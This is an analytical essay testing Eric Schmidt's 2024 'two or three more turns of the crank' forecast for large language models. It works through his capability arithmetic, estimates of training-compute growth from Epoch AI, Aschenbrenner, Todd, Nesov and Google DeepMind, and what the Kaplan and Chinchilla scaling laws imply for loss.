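# Will more compute still yield transformative AI? The "turns of the crank" argument and its assumptions

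## What does the "turns of the crank" argument claim?

The "turns of the crank" argument is a forecast about large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers have improved these models in large part by making them bigger and using more computing power. The forecast is that if developers continue this for a few more generations, each several times as capable as the last, AI systems will be 50 or 100 times as powerful as those of 2024. The phrase comes from Eric Schmidt, chief executive of Google from 2001 to 2011, who used it in the 14 November 2024 episode of the podcast *The Diary of a CEO*.

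The host, Steven Bartlett, asked whether Schmidt's thoughts about the future were ever less than rosy. According to Metacast's *Ex Google CEO* (2024), a machine transcript of the episode, Schmidt answered that within five years there would be "two or three more turns of the crank of these large models". He saw no evidence that the scaling laws, the fitted equations that relate a model's error to its size, data and computing power, had begun to stop. "They will eventually stop, but we're not there yet," he said. Each turn looked to him like "a factor of two, factor of three, factor of four of capability", and he went straight from that to a total, "let's just say" that the systems get "50 times or 100 times more powerful".

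He called that "a very big deal" because such systems could do physics and mathematics. He then answered Bartlett's question about the dangers, listing cyber attacks that exploit undiscovered flaws, engineered viruses, misinformation, and wars that operators fight with drones from an office. ITPro's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt rejects claims AI scaling has peaked* printed the same passage that month with one difference, "large language models" where the transcript has "large models". The transcript's wording could also cover systems that do more than process text.

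### What goes into a turn

A turn of the crank is one new generation of large models, made with a large increase in computing power, though Schmidt did not say how large. Researchers measure the computing power used to train a model, called its training compute, in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six FLOP per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

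Most of that traditionally goes into pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text. Schmidt gave a fair lay account of it on the podcast. The developers feed in nearly everything people have written, the computers run day and night for about six months, and the engineers watch the loss, the model's average prediction error, until it is low enough. This produces a raw model, which the developers then test to find out what it knows, including things they never planned for, and train to refuse dangerous requests.

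In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model attempts tasks and the training process adjusts it according to how well it did. Schmidt credits one variety, reinforcement learning from human feedback, with the success of ChatGPT. People compare two answers, and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Another variety rewards correct solutions to problems in mathematics or programming. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to teach o1, a model it released in September 2024, to reason at length before answering. Such reasoning uses inference compute, the computing power a finished model uses each time it runs. Schmidt pointed to o1 as a sign that physics and mathematics were coming within reach. He seems to have counted all of its gain as the same crank, although much of it came from something other than a bigger pretraining run.

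Methods and data also improve, so developers can reach a given level of performance with less compute. This is called a gain in algorithmic efficiency. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since some reference date, so a developer who uses four times the FLOP with methods three times as efficient has twelve times the effective compute. *Что будет после AGI* (2026) summarises in Russian an essay on the future of AI by Tim Genewein of Google DeepMind, who estimates that effective compute has grown at least tenfold a year over the past decade. In his figures, computing power per dollar grew about 1.5 times a year and the efficiency of training algorithms 3 to 6 times. Together those give 4.5 to 9 times a year, so spending would have to grow at least 1.1 to 2.2 times a year to reach ten.

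All of these measure input, but they are easily mistaken for measures of output. Ethan Mollick, a writer on AI, cited research as showing that the capabilities of language models double every 5 to 14 months. In *Evidence that LLMs are reaching a point of diminishing returns* (2024), Marcus pointed out that the study had measured how quickly the compute needed for a given performance was falling, not how quickly performance was rising.

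The growth might lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do practically any intellectual task as well as a person, or to transformative AI, which changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Transformative AI is defined by its effects, so a system could qualify despite odd gaps in its abilities. A system without gaps could in principle fail to qualify if it cost too much to run or nobody used it.

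### The dispute of November 2024

Schmidt's remarks appeared during a debate over whether scaling had stopped working. According to ITPro, The Information had reported that OpenAI's next model, Orion, improved on its predecessor by less than earlier generations had, and that the company was using other techniques to make up the difference. (OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5.) Bloomberg reported that Google's next Gemini model was falling short of expectations and that Anthropic's next Claude was late. A news report quoted in Econlib's *the importance of diminishing returns* says Orion did poorly on coding questions that were not in its training data. Windows Central's *There's no evidence scaling laws have begun to stop* (2024) gives a shortage of high-quality training text as the suspected cause. These press accounts described unreleased models that outsiders could not test.

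Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, answered online that "there is no wall". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, granted that many things could halt progress but expected developers to find ways around them, for instance by training on synthetic data, which is text that AI models generate.

The best-known sceptic was Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor at New York University, who had declared in March 2022 that deep learning was hitting a wall. In *CONFIRMED*, Marcus was responding to the first news about Orion, some days before the podcast appeared, although ITPro set his words against Schmidt's as though the two men were debating. Schmidt may not have known of the Orion reports when he spoke, since the recording could well be older than the controversy. Bartlett mentions Tesla's robotaxi announcement, which was in October 2024, and Schmidt talks about a hurricane in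 Florida as if rescuers were still at work.

Marcus and Schmidt were also talking about different things. Marcus used the phrase "a fantasy" for the idea that language models will become AGI through continued scaling, and he thought the valuations of companies such as OpenAI largely rested on that idea. He argued that a system that deals only in the statistics of language, with no explicit representation of facts and no explicit tools for reasoning over them, has no principled cure for hallucination, the confident statement of falsehoods. In his view, more compute does not supply those missing parts. Schmidt's claim that capability would multiply for another five years is compatible with everything Marcus wrote about AGI.

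Marcus and Schmidt directly disagree on one point, whether progress has slowed. Marcus held that language models had already reached diminishing returns. As evidence, he quoted the investor Marc Andreessen, who had said that the supply of graphics chips was growing at the same rate as before without matching gains in intelligence. Schmidt saw no sign of a slowdown. This is a factual disagreement that the performance of later models can settle.

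### The arithmetic

If each turn multiplies capability by *f* and the gains compound, *n* turns multiply it by *fⁿ*. The table applies this formula to Schmidt's figures and also lists how many turns it would take to reach his totals.

| Gain per turn | After two turns | After three turns | Turns needed for 50 times | Turns needed for 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4 | 8 | 5.6 | 6.6 |
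| 3 times | 9 | 27 | 3.6 | 4.2 |
| 4 times | 16 | 64 | 2.8 | 3.3 |

At Schmidt's gain of two to four times per turn, two turns multiply capability by 4 to 16 and three turns by 8 to 64. Reaching his total of 50 to 100 would take a gain of about 3.7 to 4.6 per turn over three turns, or 7 to 10 over two. His total is therefore consistent with his inputs only between 50 and 64, which requires three turns with nearly the maximum gain on each. A threefold gain, the middle of his range, yields 9 times over two turns and 27 over three. If he meant the three factors as a sequence, with the first turn worth two, the next three and the last four, the product is 24.

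Schmidt was talking off the cuff, and "let's just say" is how people introduce a round number, so it would be unfair to make too much of the gap. A fourth turn would also close most of it, since four gains of about 3.2 multiply to a hundred. Still, the gap matters to anyone who wants to check the forecast. A hundredfold gain over five years means that capability doubles every nine months. Schmidt's inputs imply a doubling time of anywhere from ten to thirty months, and the two ends of that range would lead to very different worlds by 2029. His inputs are more defensible than his total, and they better support a gain of perhaps tenfold or twenty-five-fold.

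### What Schmidt has said since

In July 2025 he said that "AI's natural limit is electricity, not chips," a constraint he had left out of the crank passage, and that the United States would need another 92 gigawatts of power (Smith, 2025, *Ex-Google CEO says superintelligence is tech's holy grail*). He also thought it reasonable to expect specialised AI "savants" in every field within five years.

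In a March 2026 conversation transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), he still said that the scaling laws were "not done yet". He was sure the curve would flatten some day and kept asking friends when, but he had seen no sign of it. He thought American investors could raise the $5 trillion that 100 gigawatts would cost over five years, at roughly $50 billion per gigawatt. But his main focus had moved from larger models to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. He described what he calls the San Francisco consensus, the belief among people who build AI that this will lead to superintelligence within two to three years, but he did not fully endorse it. He said that self-improvement was "not happening yet", that the laboratory tests that worked were limited demonstrations, and that scientists disagreed about the approach.

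Eric Schmidt's October 2026 interview with Nicolai Tangen, who heads Norway's sovereign wealth fund, was mostly about business. *Ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt worked 60-hour weeks* (Fore, 2026) quotes his guess that a company of 10,000 people has "a couple of thousand" it no longer needs. It also reports that he owns about 1 percent of Anthropic, a stake worth some $20 billion if the company reaches the stock market valuation it wants. That financial interest is relevant context, but it isn't evidence for or against his forecast. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект змінить усе* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the interview, adds the reservation that current systems cannot yet produce fundamental knowledge beyond their training data, so a model that had learned all the mathematics of 1902 would not arrive at general relativity.

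He may have changed his mind about self-improvement since then. *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt* (Mark, 2026) reproduces a social media post of 29 November that quotes him as saying it is "occurring now, this month". The blog doesn't give the occasion or the surrounding conversation, so the quotation is weak evidence without a fuller record.

### Four assumptions

The argument that more compute will yield transformative AI depends on four separate claims, and evidence for one often does not support the next.

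The argument requires the turns to arrive, so someone must find the chips, electricity, data and money for each generation. The costs grow quickly. In July 2024 Amodei spoke of models in training that cost close to $1 billion and expected runs of $10 billion and $100 billion between 2025 and perhaps 2027. The number of turns also depends on what counts as one. In InternetUA's summary of the October 2026 interview, a leading model takes six months to build and two months to test, and a new generation makes it obsolete five months after release. At that pace, five years would bring far more than Schmidt's original two or three generations, so either a turn is something bigger than a product release or his number was much too low.

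The argument requires each turn of the crank to multiply capability. Scaling laws predict loss, and a lower loss does not by itself mean that a model has two or three times as much of any ability a user would recognise. Schmidt gave no unit for capability, so "a factor of three" cannot be right or wrong, and different measures can give very different ratios for the same pair of models.

The third assumption is that the multiples compound, so that each later turn multiplies capability by as much as an earlier one. *Genesis*, the book Schmidt was promoting in 2024, goes further. Its introduction, quoted in Thoman's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt on AI*, describes powers that "increase at an accelerating rate". But if the first turn takes capability from 1 to 4 and each later turn only adds another 3, capability reaches 10 after three turns, compared with 64 if the gains compound. Genewein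 expects further scaling to raise capability, but lists diminishing returns from larger models among the obstacles, along with scarce data and the limits of physical infrastructure.

Last, the total gain has to be enough to transform society. Schmidt never said this explicitly. Elsewhere in the podcast he called AI transformative because it "touches everything", and he guessed that it would at least double everybody's productivity, but he did not tie either remark to the gain of 50 or 100 times. He doubted that AGI would arrive on "a particular day" and expected waves of innovation in one field after another, with more jobs in the end. Genewein thinks that scaling alone does not guarantee all the abilities that superintelligence would need. Conversely, a smaller gain might be enough to transform society. The Econlib article takes the disappointing reports of 2024 at face value and concludes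 that some sort of general superintelligence may come more slowly than its proponents think, but it still expects AI to transform the economy eventually. If a tenfold gain were enough for that, the errors in Schmidt's multiplication would hardly matter.

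## How big is one turn, and how many fit into five years?

Schmidt didn't say how big a turn is. The usual yardstick is OpenAI's GPT series, and most public estimates of its training compute come from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks the inputs to AI. Epoch estimates that training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP and training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵. *From GPT-4 to AGI*, a June 2024 essay in *Situational Awareness* by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, also lists Epoch's figure for GPT-2 and a range for GPT-4.

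| Model | Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of the previous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 4 × 10²¹ | |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3 × 10²³ | 75 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2 × 10²⁵ (range 8 × 10²⁴ to 4 × 10²⁵) | 67 (range 27 to 133) |

Forecasters commonly round these steps to 100, so one whole GPT number stands for a hundredfold increase in training compute. This slightly overstates the increase, since the two steps multiply to about 5,000 rather than 10,000. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 did not follow the convention.

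The step to GPT-3 took about a year, and the step to GPT-4 took nearly three. Aschenbrenner attributes the faster step to catching up, as OpenAI went from a small experiment to filling an entire data centre. After that, each new model needed a new and much bigger cluster of chips, so the slower step is the better guide to how long later turns will take.

### How fast training compute has grown

Epoch AI measured the trend on models released between 2010 and May 2024. Its database covers models it considers notable, for instance because they have more than 1,000 citations or set a record on a well-known benchmark. Epoch AI fitted an exponential curve to the frontier models, which it defines as those among the ten largest by training compute when they were released.

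Over the whole period, frontier compute grew by a factor of 5.3 a year. Growth slowed around 2018 to a factor of about 4.2 a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 3.6 to 4.9. For the ten largest language models, the factor after mid-2020 is about 5, with a wider interval of 3.1 to 7.3. Epoch also found that the compute used for the biggest models grew by a factor of 5 a year at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and 7 at Meta. It recommends a factor of 4 to 5 a year as a summary.

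Some judgement went into that figure. Epoch left out two versions of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, because most of their training compute went into simulating games. Including them lowers the rate since 2018 to 3.3 times a year. As a check, Epoch extrapolated from GPT-3 to March 2023, when GPT-4 came out. A rate of 4 gives 10²⁵ FLOP and a rate of 5 gives 3 × 10²⁵, and the estimate for GPT-4 lies between them. But GPT-4 was already in the data that produced the rate, which weakens the check. A forecaster with only pre-GPT-3 data would have had to choose between 3.2 times a year (all notable models) and 6.9 (frontier models).

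Most of the growth came from spending. Benjamin Todd's *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, written for the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, attributes a factor of 2.5 a year to larger budgets, 1.3 to faster chips and 1.3 to chips better suited to AI, which multiply to about 4.2. Epoch AI finds that training time for frontier language models has also grown, by about 1.4 times a year since 2020, but this source of growth may run out around 2027.

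### Has the rate held since 2024?

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated on 5 November 2026, still puts growth at 5 times a year for frontier language models, or a doubling every 5.2 months. But this rate is fitted over many years, so the latest year barely affects it, and it can't show whether growth has continued in 2025 and 2026. The largest training runs are a better test. According to Epoch AI, the largest known run used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. That is 25 times the compute used for GPT-4, which came out 28 months earlier, so growth averaged 4 times a year. The trend therefore held until mid-2025, at the lower end of Epoch's range.

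Epoch's summary still lists Grok 4 as the largest publicly known training run. The summary also links to polling data from July 2026, so that record had stood for at least a year. If training compute grew 4 to 5 times a year, someone should by then have trained a model with 2 to 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

Perhaps someone has, but the leading developers no longer disclose the training compute of their models, so outsiders must estimate it from chips, costs and performance. In *Old/New*, Poleg charts Epoch's database up to August 2026 and warns that estimates for recent and undisclosed models are uncertain and may change.

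There is also some evidence of a real change. In the October 2026 revision of his article, Todd writes that growth in pretraining has "slowed somewhat", which he attributes to developers finding more effective uses for their compute. He says reinforcement learning now uses most training compute, up from a tiny fraction in 2024. Total training compute may therefore have stayed on trend while pretraining fell behind. If a turn means a bigger pretraining run, the crank has slowed, but there is no clear evidence of a slowdown if a turn includes all training compute.

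Compute has less room to grow than it did in the past. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, well below the rate for training compute. The top developers have so far avoided this limit by growing faster than the world's total supply, but Epoch AI expects that to become harder within a few years as their share rises.

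### Counting the turns

If compute grows by a factor of *g* each year, it grows by a factor of *g*⁵ in five years. The number of hundredfold turns is log *g*⁵ divided by log 100, which simplifies to 2.5 × log₁₀ *g*.

| What the count includes | Growth per year | Growth over five years | Turns of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware at 4 times a year | 4 | 1,024 | 1.5 |
| Hardware at 5 times a year | 5 | 3,125 | 1.7 |
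| Hardware at 4, better methods at 3 | 12 | 248,832 | 2.7 |
| Hardware at 5, better methods at 3 | 15 | 759,375 | 2.9 |

Hardware alone does not produce Schmidt's "two or three more turns". Even if training compute grew 7.3 times a year, the top of Epoch's confidence interval for language models, five years would bring only 2.2 turns. The bottom of the interval would bring 1.2. If training compute grew no faster than chip sales do now, five years would bring one turn.

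Counting algorithmic efficiency as well as hardware brings the forecast to nearly three turns. The factor of 3 a year for efficiency has reasonable support. Todd and Aschenbrenner both use about that rate, and a study of language models from 2012 to 2023 found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, which is a gain of 2.8 times a year. So "two or three" depends on counting both, but Schmidt talked about large models and scaling laws and did not mention efficiency.

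Even then, 2.9 is on the high side, because the hundredfold convention counts only raw compute and leaves out the better methods behind GPT-4. Aschenbrenner describes GPT-3 as basically a scaled-up GPT-2 and finds many gains in method after it. He estimates that effective compute grew by 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude over the two generations from GPT-2 to GPT-4, an average of 180 to 1,000 times per generation. With turns of that size, five years of growth at 15 times a year contain 2.0 to 2.6 turns, and five years at 12 times a year contain 1.8 to 2.4. If both trends hold, two turns is a fair estimate and three is unlikely.

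Schmidt may have had a smaller turn in mind. With hardware growing 4- to 5-fold a year, three turns fit into five years if each is 10 to 15 times the compute of the last, and two turns fit if each is 32 to 56 times. Smaller turns make his count possible, but each would still have to multiply capability by two to four, with a much smaller increase in compute than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

### Forecasts built on effective compute

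Aschenbrenner's essay is the best-known careful version of the argument. He starts from GPT-4 in 2023, projects forward to the end of 2027, and measures progress in orders of magnitude.

- For hardware, he takes the historical rate of about half an order of magnitude a year. On the strength of the investments then under way, he thought two more orders "very likely" by the end of 2027 and three plausible.
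- For algorithmic efficiency he uses the same rate, and expects one to three orders of magnitude with a best guess of two. Part of his evidence is price. GPT-4 cost about as much to use at release as GPT-3 had, although it was far more capable.
- He keeps a third kind of progress out of the sum. "Unhobbling" is his word for techniques that let a model use abilities it already has, such as reasoning step by step, using tools, or working inside software that breaks a task into parts. He considers these gains about as large as the others but can't put them on the same scale.

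His total is three to six orders of magnitude of effective compute, with a best guess of about five, a factor of 100,000. His central figures add up to four to five, so his best guess depends on the larger hardware forecast. He then argues by analogy that since GPT-2 wrote like a preschooler and GPT-4 like a smart high-school student, a similar jump from GPT-4 should lead to something like an expert with a doctorate. He also expects unhobbling to turn the chatbot into an agent that can work alone for weeks. He concludes that AGI by 2027 is "strikingly plausible".

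Unlike Schmidt, Aschenbrenner names a starting model and a unit of growth. He also saw "a very real chance" that progress would stall because developers were running out of internet text to train on, though he expected them to find a way round. The weakest step in his argument is the comparison with schoolchildren. He calls it "highly imperfect", but nothing else in the argument connects the orders of magnitude to what a model can do.

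His hardware forecast has held up well so far. He called an increase of two orders of magnitude over GPT-4 very likely, which would mean a training run of 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. By July 2025 Grok 4 had covered 1.4 of those orders of magnitude, a little ahead of his trend, leaving a factor of four. A single existing data centre could supply enough compute if a developer gave the whole site over to one run. The largest known to Epoch AI, which Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, cost about $35 billion and has the computing power of roughly 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each of which performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Running the whole site for four months at 40% of its peak speed would provide nearly 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about 145 times as much as GPT-4 used. The three orders of magnitude he called plausible would take about seven such sites by the end of 2027, which looks doubtful.

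Todd's case for AGI by 2030, first published in March 2025, uses almost the same arithmetic. He multiplies growth of 4 times a year from hardware by 3 times a year from methods to get 12 times a year. Over five years, that compounds to what he rounds to 300,000 times GPT-4's effective compute by about 2028. He estimates that effective compute grew by the same factor from GPT-2 to GPT-4, so in the 2025 version he calls the resulting model "GPT-6".

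Besides pretraining, he counts three other drivers of progress: reinforcement learning that teaches models to reason, longer thinking before an answer, and the software that turns a model into an agent. In 2025 he thought reinforcement learning could be scaled up enormously, because the Chinese company DeepSeek had spent only about $1 million on compute for it in its R1 model, and the big American developers could afford $1 billion. He also expects researchers to find a new driver every year or two, as they have recently.

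That last expectation is the main assumption Todd makes that Schmidt leaves out. Todd expects new methods to take over as old ones stop producing gains, so no single scaling law has to hold for five years. The forecast can therefore survive the failure of any one method, but it is also harder to test, because a believer can explain almost any slowdown by saying the next method hasn't taken over yet.

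80,000 Hours published the revised version in October 2026, and two of the changes matter for counting turns. In 2025 Todd predicted that by around 2028 someone would have trained a model with 300,000 times GPT-4's effective compute. He now says only that it will be possible to train one. He also acknowledges that reinforcement learning now takes up most of training compute, so the compute spent on it can no longer grow faster than the total.

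The 300,000 corresponds to about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP of actual computation, a thousand times GPT-4. Todd estimates that the final training run would cost around $6 billion on a cluster worth $60 billion. Elsewhere in the revised article, he more cautiously expects the compute available for training to at least triple each year to 2028, enough for a model "over 100x bigger than GPT-4". Counting from 2023, a hundredfold increase is one turn and a thousandfold increase is one and a half.

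One reader of the 2025 version objected that the training system for GPT-6 would cost far more than the tens of billions of dollars Todd had described. GPT-6 should take 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP under the convention that each generation uses 100 times the compute of the last, and the reader estimated that a system able to supply it would cost about $360 billion. Todd replied that he counts a generation as 500 times the effective compute, part of which comes from better methods. His GPT-6 therefore needs a tenth of the hardware the reader assumed.

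The same reader doubted that methods contribute that much. Many improvements help at one scale, or with one kind of data, and stop helping when models grow by several orders of magnitude. The reader guessed that only about 1.5 times a year survives. With hardware growing 5 times a year, effective compute would then grow 7.5 times a year, which gives 2.2 hundredfold turns in five years, or fewer of Todd's larger generations. No one has measured the lasting gain directly at frontier scale, because the developers also keep that information private. Using 3 instead of 1.5 for methods multiplies the five-year total by 32, a far larger difference than using 5 instead of 4 for hardware.

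### Turns as data centres

Vladimir Nesov avoided this problem by counting only machines. In December 2024, a month after Schmidt's podcast, he used the same image in an argument headed "Two More Turns of the Crank". He started with the training systems that companies had built in 2024, which had about 100,000 H100 chips each. Each system cost around $5 billion, drew 150 megawatts, and could pretrain a model with 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in four months.

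Nesov's next turn was a system of about 1 gigawatt. Companies were building these in 2025 at $30 to $50 billion each, and he expected them to train models with 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 2026. The turn after that was a 5-gigawatt system, ready by 2028 or perhaps late 2027, which would cost $100 to $200 billion and train models with 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. These two turns multiply compute by about 12 and 10, or 125 together, which is only slightly more than one turn by the GPT convention. Two people who both predict "two more turns" can therefore differ by a factor of 80 in the compute they expect, depending on which definition they use.

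He also checked that there would be enough text. He assumed 50 trillion usable tokens, which a developer could repeat five times in training with little loss, and a model with one parameter for every 60 training tokens. That makes 250 trillion training tokens and 4.2 trillion parameters. At six FLOP per parameter per token, training would take about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, so there would be enough text for the 1-gigawatt systems. Repeating the text fifteen times would provide enough for the 5-gigawatt systems, with some loss of quality.

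The main obstacle to building a 5-gigawatt system was money. The big technology companies could pay for 1 gigawatt out of their existing budgets, but Nesov thought 5 gigawatts too much to commit "without a stronger case". He expected that case to come from the results of new models. OpenAI had just announced o3, a reasoning model that solved a quarter of the problems in a very hard mathematics test, and its successors would be able to use the 1-gigawatt systems. This links Schmidt's assumptions in a way he never mentioned, because the second turn depends on investors being impressed by the gains in capability from the first. A disappointing model could prevent the second turn even if chips and electricity were plentiful.

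Nesov's forecast has partly come true. The New Carlisle data centre has about 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity and cost what he predicted. He expected a system of that size to have the computing power of about 1.25 million H100s, but it has only a little over half that. The largest publicly known training run is still Grok 4's, at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is roughly what he thought the systems of 2024 could manage. No developer has disclosed a 2026 training run ten times larger.

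### Google DeepMind's chain of claims

To decide what kind of AI their safety plan should prepare for, Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind assume in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) that developers will keep building frontier systems in broadly the present way. They defend this assumption for the years to 2030 in separate steps.

They regard it as strongly supported that long-run gains in capability have come from large increases in compute, data and algorithmic efficiency. They then argue that all three can plausibly keep growing at their historical rates for five years. For compute, they rely on a study by Epoch researchers, which looked at electricity, chips, data and communication speed within a training run and found that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be feasible by 2030. That is 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4, or two turns of 100 times each,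 but the count starts in 2023, and the increase takes more than six and a half years if compute grows fourfold a year. If methods kept doubling in efficiency every eight months, they would add a further factor of about 1,000 over the same time.

Schmidt's argument assumes that developers will keep using the current approach. Shah and colleagues think a rival is unlikely to displace it soon, because companies have invested money and trained staff in current methods, steady progress gives them little reason to look elsewhere, and no mature alternative is in sight. They concede that as each generation becomes more expensive, the incentive to find a cheaper approach grows. A change of approach would not necessarily slow progress, but it would make forecasts based on training compute much less useful.

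Like Nesov, they think developers will spend hundreds of billions of dollars only if the models along the way keep improving enough to make large profits look likely. Those profits could be large because wages and other payments for labour make up more than half of the world's economic output.

Their standard of proof is lower than a forecaster's because a safety team has to prepare for anything plausible. If progress stalls, the plan loses some of its relevance, but the dangers will have receded too. Their agreement with Todd and Aschenbrenner on the growth of compute is also weaker evidence than it seems, because all of them took the rate from Epoch's database.

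The paper words the step from inputs to capability more cautiously than any other in the chain. It says the evidence gives "reasonable support", with some uncertainty, for expecting further scaling to keep producing "meaningful increases" in capability, and that it would be surprising if those increases stopped. It does not say how large they would be, so the chain has no equivalent of Schmidt's factor of two to four per turn.

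## What do scaling laws promise from more compute?

Schmidt's evidence for his forecast was that the scaling laws had shown no sign of stopping. If these equations keep holding for two or three more turns, each turn will produce a model that predicts text slightly better than the last, but the improvement will shrink every time.

The equations describe a language model's loss. At every point in a text, the model assigns a probability to each token that might come next. Its loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did come next, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. A loss of 1.83 nats means that the model gives the right token a geometric average probability of about 16%. Loss can't reach zero on real text, because nobody can know every next word in advance.

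### From Kaplan to Chinchilla

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They found that loss follows a power law in training compute:

L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.05

Here C is training compute, divided optimally between model size and amount of training, and C₀ is a constant that depends on the text and how it is split into tokens. In a power law, multiplying the input by a fixed factor always multiplies the output by a fixed factor, so a hundred times the compute multiplies the loss by 0.79 whether the starting model is tiny or large.

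The trend held across eight orders of magnitude of compute. Loss also followed power laws in parameters and data, with exponents of 0.076 and 0.095. Changing the ratio of the network's width to its depth by a factor of 40 had only a slight effect on loss. A developer could therefore plan around size and compute without first finding a better design.

Kaplan and colleagues advised using most of any extra compute to train a bigger model. For ten times the compute, they recommended about 5.5 times the parameters and only 1.8 times the tokens. Although loss falls faster with data than with parameters, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that they favored bigger models because these need fewer tokens to reach a given loss.

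Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind found instead, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. Kaplan's team had used one training length and one learning-rate schedule for every model, which made training on less data look less effective than it was. To test their result, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It did better on nearly every test than DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which used the same compute but had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens.

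They also fitted an equation to their results:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the loss at the end of pretraining.
- N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens.
- E is the loss of a perfect predictor, which comes from the unpredictability of text itself. The fitted value is 1.69.
- A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, with A = 406.4 and α = 0.34.
- B/D^β is the extra loss from limited training, with B = 410.7 and β = 0.28.

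The last two terms together are the reducible loss, the only part that more compute can remove.

Since compute is roughly 6 × N × D, a developer with a fixed budget can only add parameters by giving up tokens. The best split is the point at which moving a little compute either way no longer helps, which happens when α × A/N^α equals β × B/D^β. Solving for N and D gives

N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)) and D ∝ C^(α/(α+β))

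With the published exponents, those powers are 0.45 and 0.55. Putting N and D back into the equation makes both reducible terms shrink at the same rate, so the loss depends on compute alone:

L(C) = E + K / C^(αβ/(α+β))

K is a constant, and the exponent αβ/(α+β) comes to 0.154.

### Three turns, worked through

Each 100-fold increase in compute, or one turn of the crank, multiplies the reducible loss by 100^−0.154, or about 0.49. Two turns leave 24% of it and three leave 12%. The table starts from GPT-4's estimated compute and shows the loss the equation gives for the best model at each amount of compute. The right-hand columns use a later fit of the same data. The first row is not a measurement of GPT-4, whose actual loss on this kind of text is not public.

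| Training compute (FLOP) | Reducible loss, published fit | Total loss, published fit | Reducible loss, later fit | Total loss, later fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10²⁵ | 0.140 | 1.830 | 0.084 | 1.901 |
| 2 × 10²⁷ | 0.069 | 1.759 | 0.037 | 1.854 |
| 2 × 10²⁹ | 0.034 | 1.724 | 0.016 | 1.833 |
| 2 × 10³¹ | 0.017 | 1.707 | 0.007 | 1.824 |

In the published fit, the first turn lowers the loss by 0.071 nats and the third by only 0.017, although the third uses 10,000 times as much compute as the first. A million times GPT-4's compute lowers the total loss by 7% and raises the probability the model assigns to the right token from 16% to 18%. Five years of hardware growth at four times a year would increase compute a thousandfold and leave roughly a third of the reducible loss.

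The later fit comes from Epoch AI's *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024). The researchers did not have the original data, so they recovered it from a graph in the Chinchilla paper, where each dot's position gave the model's size and compute and its colour gave the loss. They fitted the same equation to 240 of the recovered runs and found that the published numbers fit them badly.

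The published equation was wrong for two reasons. Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which overstates the data term by about 13% for a typical run, and their fitting software had stopped before it found the best values, as they later confirmed. The published uncertainty interval was a clue, because it was so narrow that it would have required some 600,000 training runs. The equation also implied an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter for a model like Chinchilla, whereas the corrected equation gives about 20, the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues had used.

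With the corrected exponents, 0.348 and 0.366, each turn leaves 44% of the reducible loss, a smaller share than before, and three turns leave 8.5%. But the estimate of E rises from 1.69 to 1.82, so there is less reducible loss to begin with, and three turns lower the total loss by only 4%.

The two values of E differ by 0.12 nats, which is more than all the reducible loss the later fit predicts at GPT-4's budget. The later fit's standard error for E, 0.03 nats, is itself more than a third of that reducible loss. The Chinchilla data are good enough for deciding how to divide a compute budget, but not for estimating how much room for improvement was left after GPT-4.

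The equation also assumes fresh text for every turn. In the published fit, the best model after one turn from GPT-4's budget would train on about 260 trillion tokens, five times the amount Nesov assumed was usable.

### What it means that the laws have not stopped

If a scaling law continues to hold, its returns continue to diminish, as Kaplan and colleagues noted in 2020. Schmidt's remark that the laws had not begun to stop could therefore be true even if each turn of the crank reduced loss by less than the one before.

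The scaling law supports Schmidt's multiplication if capability means the reciprocal of reducible loss, so that halving the loss doubles the capability. Each turn, a hundredfold increase in compute, then multiplies capability by 2.0 in the published fit and 2.3 in the later one, at the low end of Schmidt's two to four. The gains would compound, because a power law gives the same ratio for every turn. Three turns would multiply capability by 8 or 12, well short of 50.

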